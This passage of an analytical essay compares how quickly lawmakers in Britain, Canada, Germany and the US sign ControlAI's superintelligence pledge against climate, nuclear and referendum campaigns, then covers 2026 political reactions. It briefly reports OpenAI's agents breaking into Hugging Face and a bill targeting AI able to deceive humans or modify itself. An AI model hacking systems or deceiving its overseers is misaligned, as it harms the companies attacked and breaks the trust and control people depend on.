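Members of the same House, elected by the same method and subject to the same whips, gave one campaign nine times as many signatures as another. That difference is larger than the one between the British and Canadian AI rates. lgonza concludes that ControlAI recruited about as fast as any campaign in the comparison, or faster. But ControlAI's total includes peers and members of the devolved parliaments. Among MPs alone, it recruited no faster than Zero Hour and much more slowly than the People's Pledge.

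Those two campaigns had advantages that ControlAI lacked. By the time Zero Hour began, Parliament had passed a climate law, adopted a net zero target and declared a climate emergency. The People's Pledge had a wealthy Labour donor as chairman, a sympathetic press and polls in which 61 per cent of the public wanted a referendum. Boris Johnson signed within ten days. Later that year, 81 Conservative MPs defied their whips to vote for a referendum, so the pledge drew on a rebellion that was already forming.

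Zero Hour is the most useful comparison because, like ControlAI, it has few staff and asks lawmakers to back a specific policy. It won the support of 192 MPs but only 54 peers, while ControlAI's supporters at Westminster are split almost equally between the two houses. Zero Hour has 75,523 registered supporters and relies on pressure from constituents, whereas ControlAI's advisers contact lawmakers directly. Peers are harder to reach through constituents, as the nuclear list also suggests, but they can accept a meeting as easily as MPs can. An appointed chamber's apparent willingness to sign may therefore depend as much on the campaign's method as on the members' freedom.

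Two Conservative groups show how party membership affects recruitment. The Conservative Environment Network, founded by party insiders, asked MPs only to affiliate with broad principles. It had more than 130 MPs at its peak, about 37 per cent of the party's total, and 49 after the party's defeat in 2024. The Net Zero Scrutiny Group, which had no staff of its own, collected about 50 names over three years for open letters against net zero policies. The Conservatives were in government for most of that time and had adopted the net zero target, so these MPs were publicly criticising their own ministers. Backbenchers can evidently do that in some numbers when trusted colleagues organise it.

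Winning supporters does not always lead to a law, but it did for the Big Ask. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the campaign began, and the bill became law in November 2008. The campaign's motion had asked for something no country had yet done, which makes it a better precedent for ControlAI than the later climate campaigns. The comparison is limited, though, because MPs in 2005 did not risk looking strange when they mentioned climate change.

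### Effort and wording

In both the nuclear and the AI campaigns, the signing rate is highest in the country where the organisers began, if the Bloc Québécois is counted as one name. ICAN started in Melbourne, and ControlAI first briefed lawmakers in London. ICAN's early contacts could explain part of Australia's lead over Germany and Canada, and ControlAI's head start could explain part of Britain's lead.

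Time matters even more in the Canadian Senate. More than 40 senators signed the nuclear pledge in just over seven years, or between five and six a year. ControlAI had four senators by June 2026, soon after it launched its Canadian pledge. If the nuclear signatures came in at a steady pace, the AI campaign was not doing badly, although it looks ten times weaker in the first table. The AI pledge's low signing rate probably reflects the campaign's age more than senators' reluctance.

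Germany's nuclear campaign had a much larger base than ControlAI's tiny German campaign. Almost 50 cities and three state governments had endorsed the treaty by the time 166 members of the Bundestag had signed. Anyone who compared the two campaigns without accounting for this would blame the Bundestag's closed lists for a result that was mostly due to a lack of campaigning.

These pledges also make it doubtful that strong wording is a large obstacle. The nuclear pledge commits lawmakers to work for a complete ban, and 8.6 per cent of MPs signed it, slightly more than signed ControlAI's milder call for regulation. The tax pledge restricts how members will vote on future bills, which neither of ControlAI's texts does. Wording may matter more when the subject is unfamiliar. Lawmakers already know that nuclear weapons exist and that taxes can rise, but superintelligence is still a prediction.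 Someone who signs a pledge against it has to accept the prediction as well as the remedy, and may look foolish if the prediction is wrong.

### American lawmakers in September 2026

Congress had shown some interest in AI risks before September. In July, six House members from both parties proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, was writing a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and said that month that it would address "catastrophic risks". Also in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face, a hack that Sobel later cited in support of his bill.

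Then Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation in the second week of September. He said that those who develop AI sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist who stayed, agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing everyone at more than 10 per cent within ten years. The Indian Express describes how politicians responded:

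- **Mark Kelly**, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote that "Washington needs to wake up and take this seriously".
- **Ted Cruz**, a Republican senator from Texas, pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks" in a television interview.
- **Anna Paulina Luna**, a Republican representative from Florida, publicly called on the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, to hold a "special session on AI".
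- **Amy Klobuchar** said that companies should have to work with government experts to test their models.

Cruz is the most striking of these, because in 2025 he had led an attempt to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. He may not have changed his mind as much as it seems, since a federal law on catastrophic risks could also replace stricter state laws. But he was now discussing the dangers on daytime television, in the same country and under the same campaign-finance rules as the year before.

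None of the four had to endorse anybody else's text. Luna demanded a debate, which committed her to no particular policy. In Mayhew's terms, they were choosing their own words for their own audiences, and they avoided the risks of signing a campaign statement. Journalists also quote the lawmakers who speak, and hundreds of others may have said nothing. Nobody has published a count of how many members mentioned extinction before and after Coxon resigned.

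That Thursday, by contrast, President Trump said he had no concerns about AI leading to human extinction, only about failing to win the race with China. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Carey's work suggests that a president can pull members of his own party away from their other loyalties, so Republicans should have become quieter after he spoke, but too few statements are known to check this. Cruz and Luna spoke out in the same week as Trump's first remark, before it was clear how firmly he would hold to it.

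### The Sanders–Casar bill

On 23 September, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar presented their bill to ban superintelligence, which they had announced earlier that month. Roll Call reports that the bill would also ban systems with certain warning signs, such as the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Companies would have to submit plans before developing advanced AI and get approval before releasing it. A new AI department would work with the State Department on international agreements for a ban.

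Sanders argued that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, letting them build more advanced systems is irresponsible. But people who share the sponsors' concern do not necessarily want their remedy. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but preferred a "more measured approach". Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who has signed the nuclear pledge, called that day for an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards, which is less than a ban.

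The three sponsors named at the launch all caucus with the Democrats. They also presented the ban as a priority for the party's possible presidential candidates, according to *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026). That could win over Democrats who want to be president. But progressive support is not guaranteed. Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, which has nearly 100 members according to NuclearBan.US, yet only nine members of Congress in total have signed the nuclear pledge.

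Congress records the date each member cosponsors a bill, so its record could show whether support spread beyond the Democrats, rose after a particular incident or fell after a remark by Trump. The American evidence could become better than the British in this respect, because ControlAI does not publish dates for its British signatures.

### The change of control in Congress

The midterm elections of 3 November changed the members of Congress but none of its rules. Democrats won both chambers, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026), based on Associated Press race calls. They took seven Senate seats from the Republicans, giving them at least 54. *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) cites an estimate of about 255 Democratic seats in the House.

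A larger Democratic party would not by itself produce many more supporters of a ban. The number of House Democrats rises by about a fifth from the 215 elected in 2024. If the same share of them sponsored the bill, it would have two or three House sponsors instead of two. The newcomers are also divided, with at least five candidates backed by the Democratic Socialists of America, who are likely to be closer to Sanders, as well as moderates who won in states Trump had carried.

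Control of the agenda matters more, because from January Democrats can decide which bills get hearings and can summon AI executives to testify. They cannot easily pass a ban, because Trump keeps his veto and has promised to become "Mr. Veto". Overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers, which is about 35 more votes than Democrats have in the House and up to 13 more than they have in the Senate. Members who cosponsor a ban in 2027 will therefore know that it is unlikely to become law. This makes it easier for those who like the message but have doubts about the details to sign on, so their support is weaker evidence of what they would do if the bill could pass.

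NPR describes an election campaign about the cost of living and perceived corruption, so the result was not a vote on superintelligence. If more members endorse a ban next year, the change of party control and the alarming news will both be possible causes. To separate them, researchers will need to compare the positions returning members took before and after the election. A returning member who refused in October and signed in February has either changed their mind or decided that signing is now safer, while a new member who signs may have held the same view for years.

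### Burnham's statement of 30 November

In Britain, Prime Minister Andy Burnham changed his message on AI. On 30 November he told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of other Commons committees, that AI was close to a "tipping point". His main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human involvement. The Associated Press (2026) reports that he cited a warning from the government's AI Security Institute, which believed, but was not certain, that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it.

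10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out Burnham's proposals. Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he hopes its members will agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. He proposed four principles: people must be able to tell when AI goes wrong and step in, developers must report what they know about the risks, independent experts must be able to check their work, and AI must be a force for good and stay out of the wrong hands. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

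This is still less than ControlAI's supporters have asked for. Downing Street does not mention extinction, a ban on superintelligence or the binding law on the most powerful models that Labour promised in 2024 in its account. It asks AI companies to be "transparent and responsible", and the only bill it mentions is the cyber security bill that Sobel had tried to amend. But Burnham had moved a long way. Less than three months earlier, his government had refused to support Sobel's ban on the day it was introduced.

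Britain and the United States had seen the same incidents and were dealing with many of the same companies, but their leaders drew opposite conclusions. Neither country's constitution required this. Trump might have listened to Coxon, and a different British prime minister might have talked only about growth. One difference is that Burnham had better official advice available. The Associated Press puts the budget of the AI Security Institute's American equivalent at about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British institute's. Lawmakers can less easily dismiss a warning as campaigning when it comes from a government body, so the institute's letter, which Burnham asked it to publish, may do more than his speech to make signing look respectable.

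Institutions affect how far a leader's opinion spreads. When a British prime minister adopts a position, about 140 MPs with government jobs are expected to follow it, and backbenchers can take the same view without defying anyone. An American president cannot expect the same of Congress, as Cruz and Luna showed. If Trump became as worried as Burnham, some Republicans would probably still oppose regulation. If Burnham endorsed ControlAI's statement, the number of MPs who had signed could quadruple within days without anyone changing their mind about AI.

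The weeks after his speech offer a way to measure how much the government's earlier position held Labour MPs back. By May, 25 of the 411 had signed. If the others were worried about contradicting ministers, Labour signatures should now rise faster than those of other parties. Doubling the Labour rate would add 25 names, which would be enough to notice. If signatures rose equally on both sides of the House, the news would explain the increase better than pressure from the whips.
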